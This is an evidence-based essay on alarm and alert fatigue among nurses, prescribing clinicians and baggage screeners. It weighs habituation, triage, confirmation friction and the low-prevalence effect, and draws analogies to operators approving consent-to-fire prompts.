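The most detailed evidence on nurses' responses comes from cameras in patients' rooms. For *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time* (2015), Bonafide and colleagues filmed 40 children and 36 nurses for 210 hours at a children's hospital. For each potentially critical alarm that went off with no clinician in the room, they timed how long the nurse took to enter or look in through a window or door. They compared this time with the number of nonactionable alarms from the same patient in the previous two hours.

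| Nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours | Modelled response time, intensive care | Modelled response time, general ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Habituation would produce this result, but the study was too small to adjust for the nurses' workload or for how ill the children were. A nurse may also have known that a child whose monitor had gone off 80 times had a badly placed sensor.

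The raw ward figures suggest that, at high exposure, nurses answered many alarms at the usual speed but left others for a very long time, rather than becoming less attentive in general. The median response time was 8.3 minutes in the most exposed group, slightly faster than the 9.8 minutes in the least exposed group. But the slowest quarter of responses took at least 58 minutes in the most exposed group, compared with at least 18 in the least exposed. The most exposed group on the ward contained only 58 alarms, so a few patients could have produced this pattern.

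A larger study by the same team did not find the effect of recent exposure. Healio's *Nurse response time to alarms varies based on intuition* (2017) reports that the researchers filmed 100 children and 38 nurses, and that only 50 of 11,745 alarms were actionable, or about 1 in 235. This time the analysis took several other factors into account, and the number of nonactionable alarms in the previous two hours made no difference to response time. Other circumstances made a large difference:

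| Circumstance | Median response time | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm for a lethal rhythm | 1.2 minutes | 10.4 minutes for other alarms |
| Nurse with one patient | 3.5 minutes | 10.6 minutes with more than two patients |
| Nurse with less than a year's experience | 4.4 minutes | 8.8 minutes with more experience |
| Earlier alarms had needed intervention | 5.5 minutes | 10.7 minutes if they had not |
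| No family in the room | 6.3 minutes | 11.7 minutes with family present |

Most of the variation in nurses' response times looks like sensible triage. Nurses came quickly when the alarm type or the patient's recent history suggested danger, and more slowly when a relative was there who could call for help. According to the Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?*, nurses responded to actionable alarms in under a minute on average. Workload probably matters too, although a nurse assigned to only one child may also respond faster because that child is likely to be sicker.

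Some of the results are consistent with habituation. Nurses responded slightly more slowly with each hour of a shift, which could be habituation or tiredness. Experienced nurses took twice as long to respond as new ones, perhaps because they had learned to ignore alarms over the years or because they were better at recognising harmless ones. Comparing one two-hour period with another can't show whether nurses have habituated, because if everyone on the unit already has after months of alarms, another 50 in an afternoon may have little further effect.

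Nurses' own explanations also suggest that they triage alarms. For *Nurse Responses to Physiologic Monitor Alarms on a General Pediatric Unit* (2019), observers followed nine nurses and recorded 207 responses. The nurses decided not to investigate 67 percent of the alarms they heard from outside the room, and usually gave a clinical reason, such as a medical team already being with the patient. However, having to explain each decision to an observer probably made the nurses deliberate more than usual. The method also can't explain the alarms that nurses never noticed.

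Emergency departments show a similar difference between serious and minor alarms. Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department*, analysed 396,011 alarms at three Swedish hospitals. Staff took a median of 11 seconds to confirm a high-severity alarm and 132 seconds to confirm a low-severity one. They estimated that an additional 100 alarms per hour would delay confirmation by less than a second for high-severity alarms and by about 21 seconds for low-severity ones. Heavy alarm traffic therefore seems to have slowed confirmation of serious alarms very little. However, staff can confirm an alarm without examining the patient, and a very fast confirmation could itself be reflexive.

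### Measuring alarm fatigue

These studies measured delays and inferred that fatigue caused them, but none measured fatigue directly. Bonafide and colleagues wrote in 2015 that little empirical evidence supported the existence of alarm fatigue in hospitals, even though regulators and safety organisations had already treated it as a major danger. *Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that the field still has no agreed measure of alarm fatigue and lacks evidence on how closely it follows the number of alarms.

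*Assessment of alarm fatigue among intensive care unit nurses* surveyed 70 nurses at a German university hospital in early 2024 with a 27-item questionnaire. Nurses who worked more than eight days a month did not report significantly more fatigue than those who worked fewer. If exposure causes alarm fatigue, one would expect some difference, but the sample was small. The questionnaire also recorded how nurses felt about alarms, and someone who has stopped noticing an alarm may not find it especially tiring.

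A direct test would vary the number of false alarms, hold workload and illness constant, and measure how often nurses miss true alarms. Because only 1 alarm in 235 is actionable, this would take a great deal of filming. Until then, the response-time studies support triage and workload as explanations better than they support short-term habituation.

### Fewer alarms

Boston Medical Center reduced audible alarms by 89 percent on one cardiology unit in a six-week pilot, without buying new equipment. Medical Xpress' *Boston Medical Center alleviates alarm fatigue by decreasing noise* (2014), a press release from the hospital, gives the results:

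| Measure | Before the pilot | During the pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Audible alarms per week | 87,823 | 9,967 |
| Alarms for fast or slow heart rate, per week | 62,793 | 3,970 |
| Noise level | 90 decibels | 72 decibels |

The aim was for every audible alarm to require action. In the hospital's data, some alarms at the middle "warning" level often came before life-threatening events, so staff raised these to "crisis", which calls for an immediate response. When an alarm did not indicate a real crisis, nurses adjusted its settings to suit the patient. About three quarters of the total reduction came from heart-rate alarms.

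According to ECRI, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates medical technology, the hospital's programme removed the sound from clinically insignificant alarms and had staff replace electrodes daily. Nurses had previously needed a doctor's order to change a setting. The programme let them make the change without waiting for the order if a second nurse checked it first, and the hospital found that this eliminated nuisance alarms much more quickly.

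Staff filed no reports of harm involving cardiac monitoring during the pilot. That is reassuring but weak evidence of safety, because the pilot covered one unit for six weeks and staff can report only the harm they notice. Patients rated the nurses as more responsive. When the hospital extended the changes to 310 beds, alarms fell by 60 percent. ECRI also repeats the hospital's statement that these units had had no incident reports or "code blues" (calls for a cardiac or respiratory arrest) since the pilot. That is hard to believe for so many cardiac patients, unless the hospital meant only events connected with alarms.

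Hospitals that agree on the principle can still disagree about which alarms matter. Boston classed accelerated ventricular rhythm, an abnormal heart rhythm of moderate speed, as a crisis alarm. Drew and colleagues objected that guidelines recommend no treatment for it, and that none of the 4,361 such alarms in their study was associated with a cardiac arrest. Their hospital changed the alarm to a silent message, which they expected to eliminate more than 4,000 audible alarms a month.

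New alarm settings don't always do much to reduce alarm fatigue. *Changes in Default Alarm Settings and Standard In-Service are Insufficient to Improve Alarm Fatigue in an Intensive Care Unit* describes a transplant and cardiac unit that switched off several rhythm alarms, delayed low-oxygen alarms by ten seconds, lowered the volume of minor alarms and trained its nurses.

Raising an alarm limit makes the monitor less likely to go off for any patient, including one in trouble. In signal detection terms, it changes the monitor's response criterion. Better filtering could improve its sensitivity instead. Drew and colleagues checked a set of false asystole alarms and found that in 91 percent of them, a heartbeat was clearly visible in at least one of the seven available electrical signals. Software that used all seven could have avoided many of these alarms without taking longer to detect a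 stopped heart.

Drew and colleagues also calculated that a ventricular tachycardia alarm that waited ten seconds would have removed 85 percent of the true but mostly harmless alarms and still gone off for all 12 life-threatening episodes. They considered a 30-second wait too long because each of the 12 was a cardiac arrest. These estimates come from recordings, so they don't show how nurses would respond to the quieter monitor.

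US accreditation rules leave such choices to hospitals. Alarm safety became a national patient safety goal in 2014, and since January 2026 the requirement has been part of the Joint Commission's *National Performance Goals* (2025). These replaced the older goals without adding requirements, according to OR Manager's *Joint Commission releases National Performance Goal briefs* (2025). Hospitals must identify their most important alarms and set policies for managing them, including who may change the limits or turn an alarm off. The requirement does not cap the number of alarms or specify a response time.

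### Ignoring an alarm and approving a shot

When a nurse stops responding to a monitor's alarms, the patient goes without help, but when an operator stops responding to consent-to-fire prompts, the weapon does not fire. That is dangerous if the threat is real and harmless if the target is wrong. Firing at a wrong target requires the operator to actively approve the prompt, which habituation alone does not explain. The operator must also have a habit of approving, trust the machine, or want to get on with the engagement.

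The warning sign is therefore a slow response in an inattentive nurse but a fast one in an operator who approves reflexively. The closest hospital parallel to reflexive approval is silencing an alarm, a quick action that ends the interruption. The nurse studies apply more directly to a weapon that fires unless an operator vetoes the shot, because doing nothing then lets a wrong engagement go ahead.

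Operators at a weapons console would also find it harder to triage prompts than nurses did alarms. Nurses could tell a lethal-rhythm alarm from a minor one by its type, and they knew the patient or could look through the window. A consent-to-fire prompt for a misidentified airliner may look exactly like one for a missile, and the operator may be unable to see the aircraft directly.

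## Prescribing prompts: a click, a retyped identity, a forced stop

When a doctor orders a drug on a hospital computer, the software may show an alert, for instance that the drug interacts badly with another one the patient takes. The doctor can change the order or override the alert, which sends the order on. Overriding an alert therefore approves the order, so it resembles consent to fire more closely than a nurse's failure to answer a monitor alarm does. Hospitals have run randomised trials comparing a simple click with more demanding confirmations.

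### How often doctors override drug alerts

Doctors override most alerts about drug interactions. *Exploring Alert Fatigue, Mitigation Strategies, and Enhancing Drug-Drug Interaction Alert Acceptance* (O'Sullivan, Starkey and Pirmohamed, 2025) reports a pooled override rate of 79.8 percent, with rates in individual studies ranging from 55.4 to 95.7 percent.

Many of these overrides are correct, for instance when the doctor knows about the interaction and plans to monitor the patient. Estimates of how many overrides are inappropriate range from 3.2 percent to over 90 percent, so nobody can infer from the override rate what share of errors the alerts catch. Alerts can also help even when doctors dismiss most of them. *The Effect of Computerized Alerts on Prescribing and Patient Outcomes* covers 69 studies, almost all of which reported better prescribing.

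Some overrides are clearly reflexive, though. In a hospital survey, *Physicians' Perspectives on Prescription Alerts*, more than half the doctors admitted they occasionally delete alerts without reading them thoroughly.

The most detailed study of what drives overrides comes from a network of community clinics in and around New York City. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues analysed three and a half years of records from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017). A typical clinician received over 4,000 reminders a year about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and nearly 1,000 drug alerts. Clinicians accepted about a fifth of the reminders and fewer than 1 percent of the drug alerts.

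Clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept a reminder for each additional one they received per visit. They were a further 10 percent less likely for each increase of five percentage points in the share of reminders they had already seen for the same patient that year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no difference.

These comparisons are between clinicians, and those with many reminders per visit may have had sicker patients. After clinicians had overridden a drug alert once, they overrode it 99.9 percent of the time when it appeared again for the same patient. They may have been acting by reflex, or standing by a decision that was right the first time.

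Ancker and colleagues also looked for the decline over time that habituation would predict. They followed six newly introduced reminders and found an early peak and then a fall only in the one for flu vaccination, probably because patients had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Six reminders is a small sample, however, and they cite another study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50 to 35 percent over 36 weeks.

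Clinicians may be less likely to dismiss an alert that is usually worth reading. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* concerns a warning about common painkillers for patients whose genes make them slow to break the drugs down. Clinicians accepted between 60 and 66 percent of these warnings in every year from 2020 to 2024. They accepted only 40 percent when the patient had a record of taking such a painkiller, while the study's counts imply that they accepted 96 percent when there was no such record. The difference looks like judgment, since a patient who has already taken the drug without trouble is less of a worry.

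A high override rate is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue in measurable terms. They recommend measuring it as a sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. An auditor of a weapon console would likewise need a record of how well operators responded when the prompt was new.

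### An overdose that passed three people

In 2013 a University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) hospital gave a 16-year-old boy 38½ antibiotic tablets instead of one. The intended dose was 160 milligrams. According to EyeWorld, the software defaulted to milligrams per kilogram for patients under 40 kilograms, so the order became 160 milligrams per kilogram of the boy's weight.

The software warned of the overdose. The doctor reconfirmed the order anyway, the pharmacist processed it and the nurse gave the boy the tablets, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Why we still need human relationships in an era of digital medicine* (2015). Staff often overrode alerts because there were so many, and the system did not distinguish grave errors from trivial ones. The boy had a seizure and stopped breathing, but survived. The nurse later told Robert Wachter, a UCSF doctor who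 wrote a book about the case, that she had thought "what a good kid he is to take all of these pills", The World's *When technology goes wrong in your doctor's office* (2016) reports.

*The Pharmacist*, a chapter of Wachter's book, explains that a pharmacist had to sign off on every paediatric order before it could reach a nurse. If three people in such a chain each miss one error in ten, and do so independently, only 1 error in 1,000 gets past all of them. But each person can take the previous approval as evidence that the order is right, and the more they do so, the less each extra check adds.

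### A click against retyping the patient's identity

Prescribing software also has to deal with orders for the wrong patient, which are usually slips. A doctor who has switched records to deal with an interruption may still have that record open when ordering a drug for someone else. The doctor knows whom they want to treat, so noticing the name on the screen is enough to catch the error.

Adelman, Kalkut and colleagues (2013), in *Understanding and preventing wrong-patient electronic orders*, found a way to count these slips from computer records. They searched for orders that a clinician placed, retracted within 10 minutes and then placed for a different patient within the next 10 minutes. To check the method, researchers telephoned clinicians soon after such events and found that 170 of 223 (76 percent) were wrong-patient orders.

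The search suggested that clinicians at four hospitals had placed 5,246 orders for the wrong patient in 2009. Columbia University's *Our Impact*, a page from Adelman's research centre, gives the rate as 58 per 100,000 orders. Voluntary reports had suggested about nine wrong-patient orders a year at an average hospital.

Adelman and colleagues then randomly assigned 4,028 clinicians to one of three groups and compared the groups over 901,776 ordering sessions between December 2010 and June 2011.

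| Group | What the clinician had to do before ordering | Odds of a retract-and-reorder event, relative to control (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Nothing extra | 1 |
| Single click | Click to confirm the patient's name, sex and age, shown on the screen | 0.84 (0.72–0.98) |
| Forced re-entry | Enter the patient's initials, sex and age | 0.60 (0.50–0.71) |

The click reduced the odds by 16 percent, a barely statistically significant effect. Forced re-entry, a confirmation that makes the user type or select the key facts again, reduced them by about 40 percent. Both groups could see or easily find the same information, so re-entry probably worked better because it made clinicians use it.

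The true effects may be somewhat larger, because about a quarter of the events that the search flagged were not wrong-patient orders, and there is no reason to expect an identity check to prevent those. If the checks prevented none of them, the click stopped about a fifth of the real errors and re-entry about half.

However, the method counts only errors that clinicians noticed and corrected. The most dangerous errors are those nobody notices, and the trial's conclusions depend on assuming that the prompts reduced these too. A confirmation could even make some clinicians more certain that they had the right patient, and so less likely to discover a mix-up afterwards. The search would then find fewer errors, which would look like an improvement.

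At least half of the errors still occurred with re-entry, probably in part because a clinician can copy the initials and age from the open record, and the computer accepts them even if that record is the wrong one. Re-entry works best when the person enters what they already know about the intended patient, and many weapon operators would have no such independent knowledge of a target.

Re-entry also takes longer. *Preventing Wrong-Patient Electronic Orders in the Emergency Department* reports that it added 6.6 seconds per ordering session in Adelman's trial. The emergency department described in the paper introduced a similar check, using initials and year of birth, and near misses fell by 35 percent in an eight-week pilot. The check added 6.2 seconds on average, but only 4.0 seconds for clinicians more familiar with it, who may have become quicker at typing or begun to think less about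 what they typed.

### A short enforced delay, after two years

Adelman's trial lasted about half a year, too short to tell whether re-entry would keep working through years of daily use. The best long-term evidence is about a different kind of confirmation.

Green, Hripcsak and colleagues (2015), in *Intercepting Wrong-Patient Orders in a Computerized Provider Order Entry System*, studied a screen that five emergency departments in New York City had added to their ordering software. At the start of each session, clinicians had to wait 2.5 seconds and then confirm the patient's identity. Wrong-patient orders, counted with the retract-and-reorder method, fell by 30 percent immediately and were still 24.8 percent below the original rate after two years.

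By contrast, the unchanging warning in the phone experiment by Vance and colleagues lost much of its effect on students within three weeks, although they saw it fewer than five times each weekday. NEJM Journal Watch reports that the emergency screen added 2.1 minutes per shift, which is about 30 screens per shift at the average viewing time of 4.2 seconds.

Several things could explain the difference. The delay may interfere with the habit of clicking immediately, because an immediate click no longer dismisses the screen. Emergency doctors also have a better reason to care than students reviewing apps. Some of the fading may have happened in the first few days, in which case the initial figure of 30 percent already includes it.

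A less encouraging explanation is staff turnover. According to The Hospitalist, trainee doctors placed about half of the orders, and trainees move on, so some of the people who saw the screen after two years had probably not been there at the start. The result shows that the screen kept preventing errors in the department, but not that any individual kept paying attention to it for two years. The department-wide result may be more relevant to a weapon crew with regular rotations.

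The study was not randomised, and other things could have changed over the two years. But Green and colleagues compared the emergency departments with hospital inpatients, for whom there was no such screen, and still found the immediate reduction. This 30 percent is hard to compare with the 40 percent for re-entry because the hospitals and study designs differed.

Clinicians viewed the screen for an average of 4.9 seconds when they reported that they had the wrong patient and 4.1 seconds when they did not. Viewing times varied so much (standard deviation 4.0 seconds) that this 0.8-second difference is no use for judging a single approval. An auditor trying to identify reflexive approvals by their speed would probably have the same difficulty with an operator who always waits out an enforced delay.

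Counting refusals can also mislead, because the screen's benefit could be much smaller or much larger than the count suggests. In Green's study, clinicians backed out of about 5 sessions per 1,000 because they had the wrong patient, but the measured error rate fell only from 2.0 to 1.4 per 1,000 orders. Most of the clinicians who backed out may have been about to notice the error anyway. Or many might never have noticed it, in which case the retract-and-reorder method would have missed their errors.

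### The hard stop that a review board halted

A hospital can also make an order very difficult to approve. Strom and colleagues (2010) tested such a "nearly hard stop" in a randomised trial with almost 2,000 clinicians in Philadelphia. The stop applied to orders combining warfarin, which prevents blood clots, with the antibiotic trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, which can dangerously increase warfarin's effect. Clinicians in one group had to telephone the pharmacy to order the two together, according to HCPLive's *Do CPOE Alerts Do More Harm Than Good*. The other group followed the hospitals' standard practice.

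In the trial, a response counted as desired if the clinician did not reorder the drug within 10 minutes of the alert. Penn Medicine, the university's health system, reports that this happened after 57.2 percent of alerts with the hard stop and 13.5 percent without it. This roughly fourfold difference is much larger than the effect of any click or delay in the wrong-patient studies, although those studies measured something different.

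After about six months, the university's review board ended the trial early. Four patients in the hard-stop group had not received one of the drugs when they needed it, though none came to harm. The trial produced 342 alerts in total, and only some were hard stops, so more than 1 in 100 hard stops delayed necessary treatment.

The measure of success could not reveal this problem, because giving up on a drug that the patient needs counts as a desired response. The result is therefore evidence that doctors' response criterion shifted, not that their sensitivity improved.

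A forced stop on a weapon console would put the people the weapon protects at risk. A patient can often wait a few hours for an antibiotic, but a crew that has to telephone for permission may run out of time to intercept a missile.

### What friction costs

Even a few seconds add up when a confirmation appears in every session. Green and colleagues calculated that their screen took 1.5 hours of doctors' time for each retract-and-reorder event it prevented. At 4.2 seconds per view, that is nearly 1,300 views, about as many as one doctor would have in 43 shifts.

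The price rises as errors become rarer. In Adelman's hospitals there were 58 wrong-patient orders per 100,000, less than a third of the rate in Green's emergency departments. If clinicians had to re-enter the patient's identity for each of those 100,000 orders, it would take 100,000 × 6.6 seconds, or about 183 hours, and a reduction of 40 percent would prevent about 23 errors. That is roughly 8 hours for each. (The real figure would be lower, because a session can include several orders.)

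People also find ways around safeguards that slow them down. US federal guidance used to advise hospitals to let clinicians open only one patient record at a time. Weatherford, Grauer and colleagues (2026), in *Developing updated and new guidance to promote reliable patient identification*, explain why the guidance dropped this advice. A randomised trial and several other studies found that the limit did not reduce wrong-patient errors, and clinicians reported evading it by using a colleague's login or giving orders verbally. Staff can also defeat barcode checks by scanning a copy of a patient's wristband away from the bedside, so that the computer records a confirmation although nobody has checked the patient.

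Better information can achieve a reduction similar to that from forced re-entry, without a prompt. Rzewnicki, Kanvinde and colleagues (2024), in *Association of patient photographs and reduced retract-and-reorder events*, found that the odds of a retract-and-reorder event at a children's hospital system were 40 percent lower when the record displayed the patient's photograph. The comparison is observational, so patients with photographs may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. But *Association of Display of Patient Photographs in the Electronic Health Record*, a study of more than 2.5 million orders, also found fewer errors with photographs, and its researchers point out that photographs take none of the clinician's time and carry no risk of alert fatigue.

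More distinctive names also help. Newborns often have temporary names such as "Babygirl Jackson" and "Babygirl Johnson". When a neonatal intensive care unit switched to names based on the mother's, such as "Wendysgirl Jackson", the odds of a wrong-patient order fell by 36 percent, according to Columbia University.

The current federal guide, *SAFER Guide 6. Patient Identification* (Flanagan, Singh and colleagues, 2025), reflects this evidence. It recommends photographs throughout the record and mentions re-entry as one alternative for hospitals that cannot display them. It also advises re-entry, distinctive names or both in newborn units, where twins and triplets make mix-ups more likely.

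### Saving friction for the dangerous cases

Hospitals can reduce the burden of strong confirmations by using them only for the most dangerous orders. *Effectiveness of the Prospective Prescription Review System in Reducing Irrational Prescriptions*, a 2026 study of a specialist hospital, reports how often alerts at three levels stopped a flagged prescription.

| Alert level | Alerts | Prescriptions stopped |
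|---|---|---|
| Mandatory | 3,427 | 96.9% |
| Warning | 68,341 | 54.2% |
| Reminder | 52,146 | 1.0% |

Fewer than 3 percent of the alerts were at the mandatory level. Mandatory alerts leave doctors little choice, so their high success rate does not show that doctors read them carefully. The levels also covered different kinds of error, so the table cannot show the effect of moving an alert from one level to another. The researchers recommend keeping low-risk problems at the reminder level to limit interruptions. But reminders changed only 517 prescriptions out of more than 52,000, and any that still interrupt doctors probably do more harm than good.

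Other researchers want to remove false alerts. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (2026) looks for allergy alerts that a hospital could filter out because the patient's record shows they have tolerated the drug. The evidence for such methods is still thin. *Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a 2026 review, notes that only single-site studies have shown tiered alerts, required justifications and machine-learning filters to be feasible.

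Tiers and filters also depend on software that can recognise the dangerous case. A tiered system could easily have given the UCSF overdose its strongest alert, because the dose was far above a known limit. Software that has misidentified an airliner as a missile with high confidence has no such limit to check against, and would put the engagement in the routine tier.

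## Airport baggage screening: rare threats and planted test images

When software misidentifies an airliner and treats the engagement as routine, the operator has to spot one wrong target in a long run of right ones. Airport baggage screeners have a similar problem, because nearly every bag they see is harmless. Many airports insert artificial threats, called planted cases, into real work to try to keep screeners alert and to measure their catch rate.

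The images are hard to read. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training* describes how X-ray machines colour objects by density, so that metal looks blue, organic material orange and very dense objects black. Most objects are partly transparent, so where they overlap, their colours blend and their outlines blur. According to *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, screeners decide within seconds whether a bag is harmless or needs a second search, typically by hand and with a test for traces of explosives.

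### Long watches and rare targets

In the 1940s the psychologist Norman Mackworth investigated why British radar operators missed signals late in their shifts. He had people watch a pointer move in equal steps around a blank clock face for two hours and respond whenever it jumped twice the usual distance. They missed noticeably more of these jumps after the first half hour. Psychologists call this drop in detection over time vigilance decline.

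Mackworth's signals lasted only a moment, so a brief lapse of attention was enough to miss one. A bag image, however, stays on the screen until the screener decides. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* draws this contrast between screening and the older vigilance tasks. People still miss rare targets in images they can study for as long as they like.

In 2005, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in simulated X-ray images of bags and varied how many of the images contained one. The volunteers missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, 16 percent when 1 in 10 did and 30 percent when 1 in 100 did. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) describes later experiments that found the same low-prevalence effect in simpler displays, such as a letter T hidden among Ls.

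How often people miss a target depends on how rare that kind of target is, as well as on how rare targets are overall. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches by people playing a baggage-screening game. Of the 78 illegal items in the game, 30 each appeared in fewer than 0.15 percent of bags. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports that players found these very rare items 27 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent for items that appeared in more than 1 percent of bags. Players also had less practice at recognising the very rare items, so caution about rare events may not explain the whole gap.

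An operator at a weapon console might therefore become good at refusing the most common kind of wrong target, such as an airliner near a busy airport, but still miss an unusual one, such as a friendly helicopter returning with a broken transponder.

### How misses can rise without any loss of sensitivity

Signal detection theory offers an explanation in which screeners see rare weapons just as well as common ones. Suppose each bag gives the screener some amount of evidence for a weapon. The amount varies, but bags with weapons average 3 standard deviations more evidence than harmless bags, so d′ = 3. The screener stops a bag when the evidence exceeds a threshold, called the response criterion.

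The following table takes the miss rates of 7 and 30 percent from the 2005 experiment and calculates the rest from the assumed d′.

| | Criterion when weapons are common | Criterion when weapons are rare |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, in standard deviations above the average harmless bag | 1.52 | 2.48 |
| Weapons missed | 7% | 30% |
| Harmless bags stopped | 6.4% | 0.7% |
| Expected errors in 1,000 bags, 10 of them with weapons | 0.7 weapons missed, 63 harmless bags stopped | 3 weapons missed, 7 harmless bags stopped |

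Sensitivity is the same in both columns. The screener in the second column misses four times as many weapons but makes about 10 errors instead of 64, so the stricter criterion makes sense for anyone who wants to make as few errors as possible. But it is a bad policy for an airport, because a missed bomb is much worse than a needless search.

Experiments consistently find a shift of this kind. Cox (2026) notes in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* that rarity typically reduces both correct detections and false alarms, as in the table. It is less clear whether rarity also reduces sensitivity, and Chen and Howe cite studies on both sides.

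### Hasty answers, short searches and strict criteria

Psychologists disagree about how much of the low-prevalence effect comes from this shift. In *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search* (2007), Fleck and Mitroff argued that many misses are slips of the hand. Someone who has pressed "no target" fifty times in a row may press it again before registering the target. People caught many of their own mistakes when Fleck and Mitroff let them correct their previous answer.

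Chen and Howe report that letting people correct their answers helps mainly in easy searches with few objects. In harder searches, people kept missing rare targets even when they could correct their answers or had to confirm them. This suggests that an "undo" button would prevent only some misses, and only when the decision can be undone.

Another explanation is that people stop searching too early. When targets are rare, they answer "no target" faster, and *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that they also look at fewer objects. If so, longer searches should help, but Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list several failed attempts to make people search for longer. One experiment made people wait before they could answer. Others used an eye tracker to show people which parts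 of the image they had not yet looked at, but their searches became no more thorough.

An enforced delay did reduce wrong-patient orders in New York's emergency departments. It may have worked there because a doctor who has opened the wrong record only has to glance at the name to notice, while a screener has to find a weapon among overlapping objects and recognise it from an odd angle. A delay on a weapon console would probably help most with errors that are obvious once the operator looks.

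Hasty answers, short searches and strict criteria for reporting a target can all contribute to misses. Becker and colleagues tracked the eyes of 32 students who searched for a T or an O among 24 letters. In the ordinary condition, the students missed 32 percent of the targets. They never looked at a little over half of the targets they missed, and they looked at the rest without recognising them. Searching longer could help only with the targets they hadn't looked at.

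Early quitting may matter less on radar, where the tracks move. *Activation thresholds, not quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect*, a study of moving displays, attributes the higher miss rate for rare targets to how strongly an object must stand out before people examine it, rather than to people ending their search too early.

Having people pick out the most suspicious object does not solve the problem either. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which people had to pick the item that looked most like the target, whether or not a target was present. The low-prevalence effect disappeared, but this method would stop every bag. Gillies and Kosovicheva therefore added a second step, in which people decided whether the item they had picked was a target, and the effect came back. This step is the closest laboratory equivalent of a consent-to-fire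 prompt, which also presents one object and requires a yes or no.

According to Scientific American's *Why We Don't See Lions, Bombs and Breast Cancers*, trying harder does little because people have little voluntary control over how they search. Incentives may help somewhat. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, people found rare targets faster and more accurately when rewards differed between targets, but prevalence still influenced them more than reward did.

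### Breast-screening readers and airport officers

Laboratory volunteers have little at stake, so the effect might disappear among professionals. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, tested this at a large US hospital. Over nine months they added 100 mammograms, 50 with cancer and 50 without, to the normal work of 14 radiologists. Cancer is present in about 0.3 percent of screening mammograms, and the planted cases raised this only to about 1 percent. None of the radiologists reported recognising a planted case. Nine months later, six of them read all 100 in a single laboratory session, where half of the cases had cancer.

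| | Cancers missed | Healthy cases flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Normal work, about 1% with cancer | 30% | 20% |
| Laboratory session, 50% with cancer | 12% | 27% |

In the laboratory, all six readers found 7 of the 15 cancers that the radiologists had missed in their normal work, so the signs of those 7 were visible, at least to someone who expected them.

The rates in the table correspond to a d′ of about 1.4 in normal work and 1.8 in the laboratory. If that difference is real, a stricter criterion explains only part of the extra misses in normal work, and the radiologists were also worse at telling cancer from healthy tissue there. These figures are rough because they pool different readers and the difference in false alarms was not statistically significant.

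The two settings also differed in the consequences of a false alarm. In the laboratory, a false alarm sends no healthy woman for further tests, which gives radiologists a reason to flag more cases there, whatever the prevalence. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation can't explain the result because radiologists should care more about apparently real patients than about an experiment, but that doesn't rule out this explanation. A cleaner comparison would be hard to arrange, because radiologists would notice at once if half of their ordinary patients had cancer.

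Chen and Howe cite a study by Wolfe and colleagues in which trained US transportation security officers also missed more targets when targets were rare. Experience with real bags evidently does not remove the effect, and there is little reason to expect that experience with real radar tracks would.

Software assistance does not necessarily remove the problem either. The planted mammograms came with marks from computer-aided detection, an older form of AI assistance, and the radiologists still missed 30 percent of the cancers. The marks may have prevented some misses, but the study did not compare radiologists' performance with and without them.

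AI could also help by clearing harmless bags before people screen them, so that threats are less rare in the bags that remain. If 1 bag in 1,000 contains a threat, and software clears 90 percent of the harmless bags without clearing any threats, the share of bags with threats among those left for human screeners would rise from 0.1 to about 1 percent. But no person would see a threat that the software cleared by mistake. On a weapon console that requires consent for every engagement, better targeting software would instead make wrong proposals rarer, which should make each one harder for the operator to catch.

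### Threat image projection

Since airports can't make real weapons more common, many of them add artificial ones, often because regulations require it. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, explain how the method works:

1. The system selects an X-ray image of a gun, knife, bomb or other threat from a library and chooses a position for it in the image of a real passenger's bag.
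2. It merges the two images, adjusting the colour and brightness of the threat to fit the objects that overlap it.
3. The screener sees the combined image in the normal flow of work and decides whether to stop the bag.
4. If the screener stops it, a message immediately reveals that the threat was artificial.
5. The system logs the result and calculates the share of planted threats that each screener catches.

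At many European airports, a screener whose catch rate falls below a minimum has to retrain and pass an image test before returning to work. The US has a similar rule based on monthly results.

Screeners catch most planted threats. Riz à Porta and colleagues found an average catch rate of 88 percent at one European airport and cite earlier studies with rates between about 80 and 90 percent.

Screeners have done much worse in undercover tests. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites a miss rate of 95 percent for US screeners, taken from 2015 press reports about tests in which agents tried to carry mock weapons and explosives through checkpoints. The two figures measure different things, because some of the undercover tests relied on body searches, and the agents were trying to get past the checkpoint. Still, an airport that knew only its catch rate for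 planted images could be far too confident in its screening.

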